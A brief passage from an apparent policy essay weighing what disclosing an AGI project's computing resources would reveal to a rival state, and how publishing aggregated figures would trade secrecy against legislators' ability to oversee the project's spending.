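The rival could not have learned that number from satellite images. Disclosure would therefore tell the rival more that it didn't already know if the project rented its computing than if it had its own campus, and citizens would have fewer other ways to find out about a rented project. If the government published a delayed total for AI computing across several agencies, the rival would learn less, but legislators would find it harder to see how much went to the AGI project.
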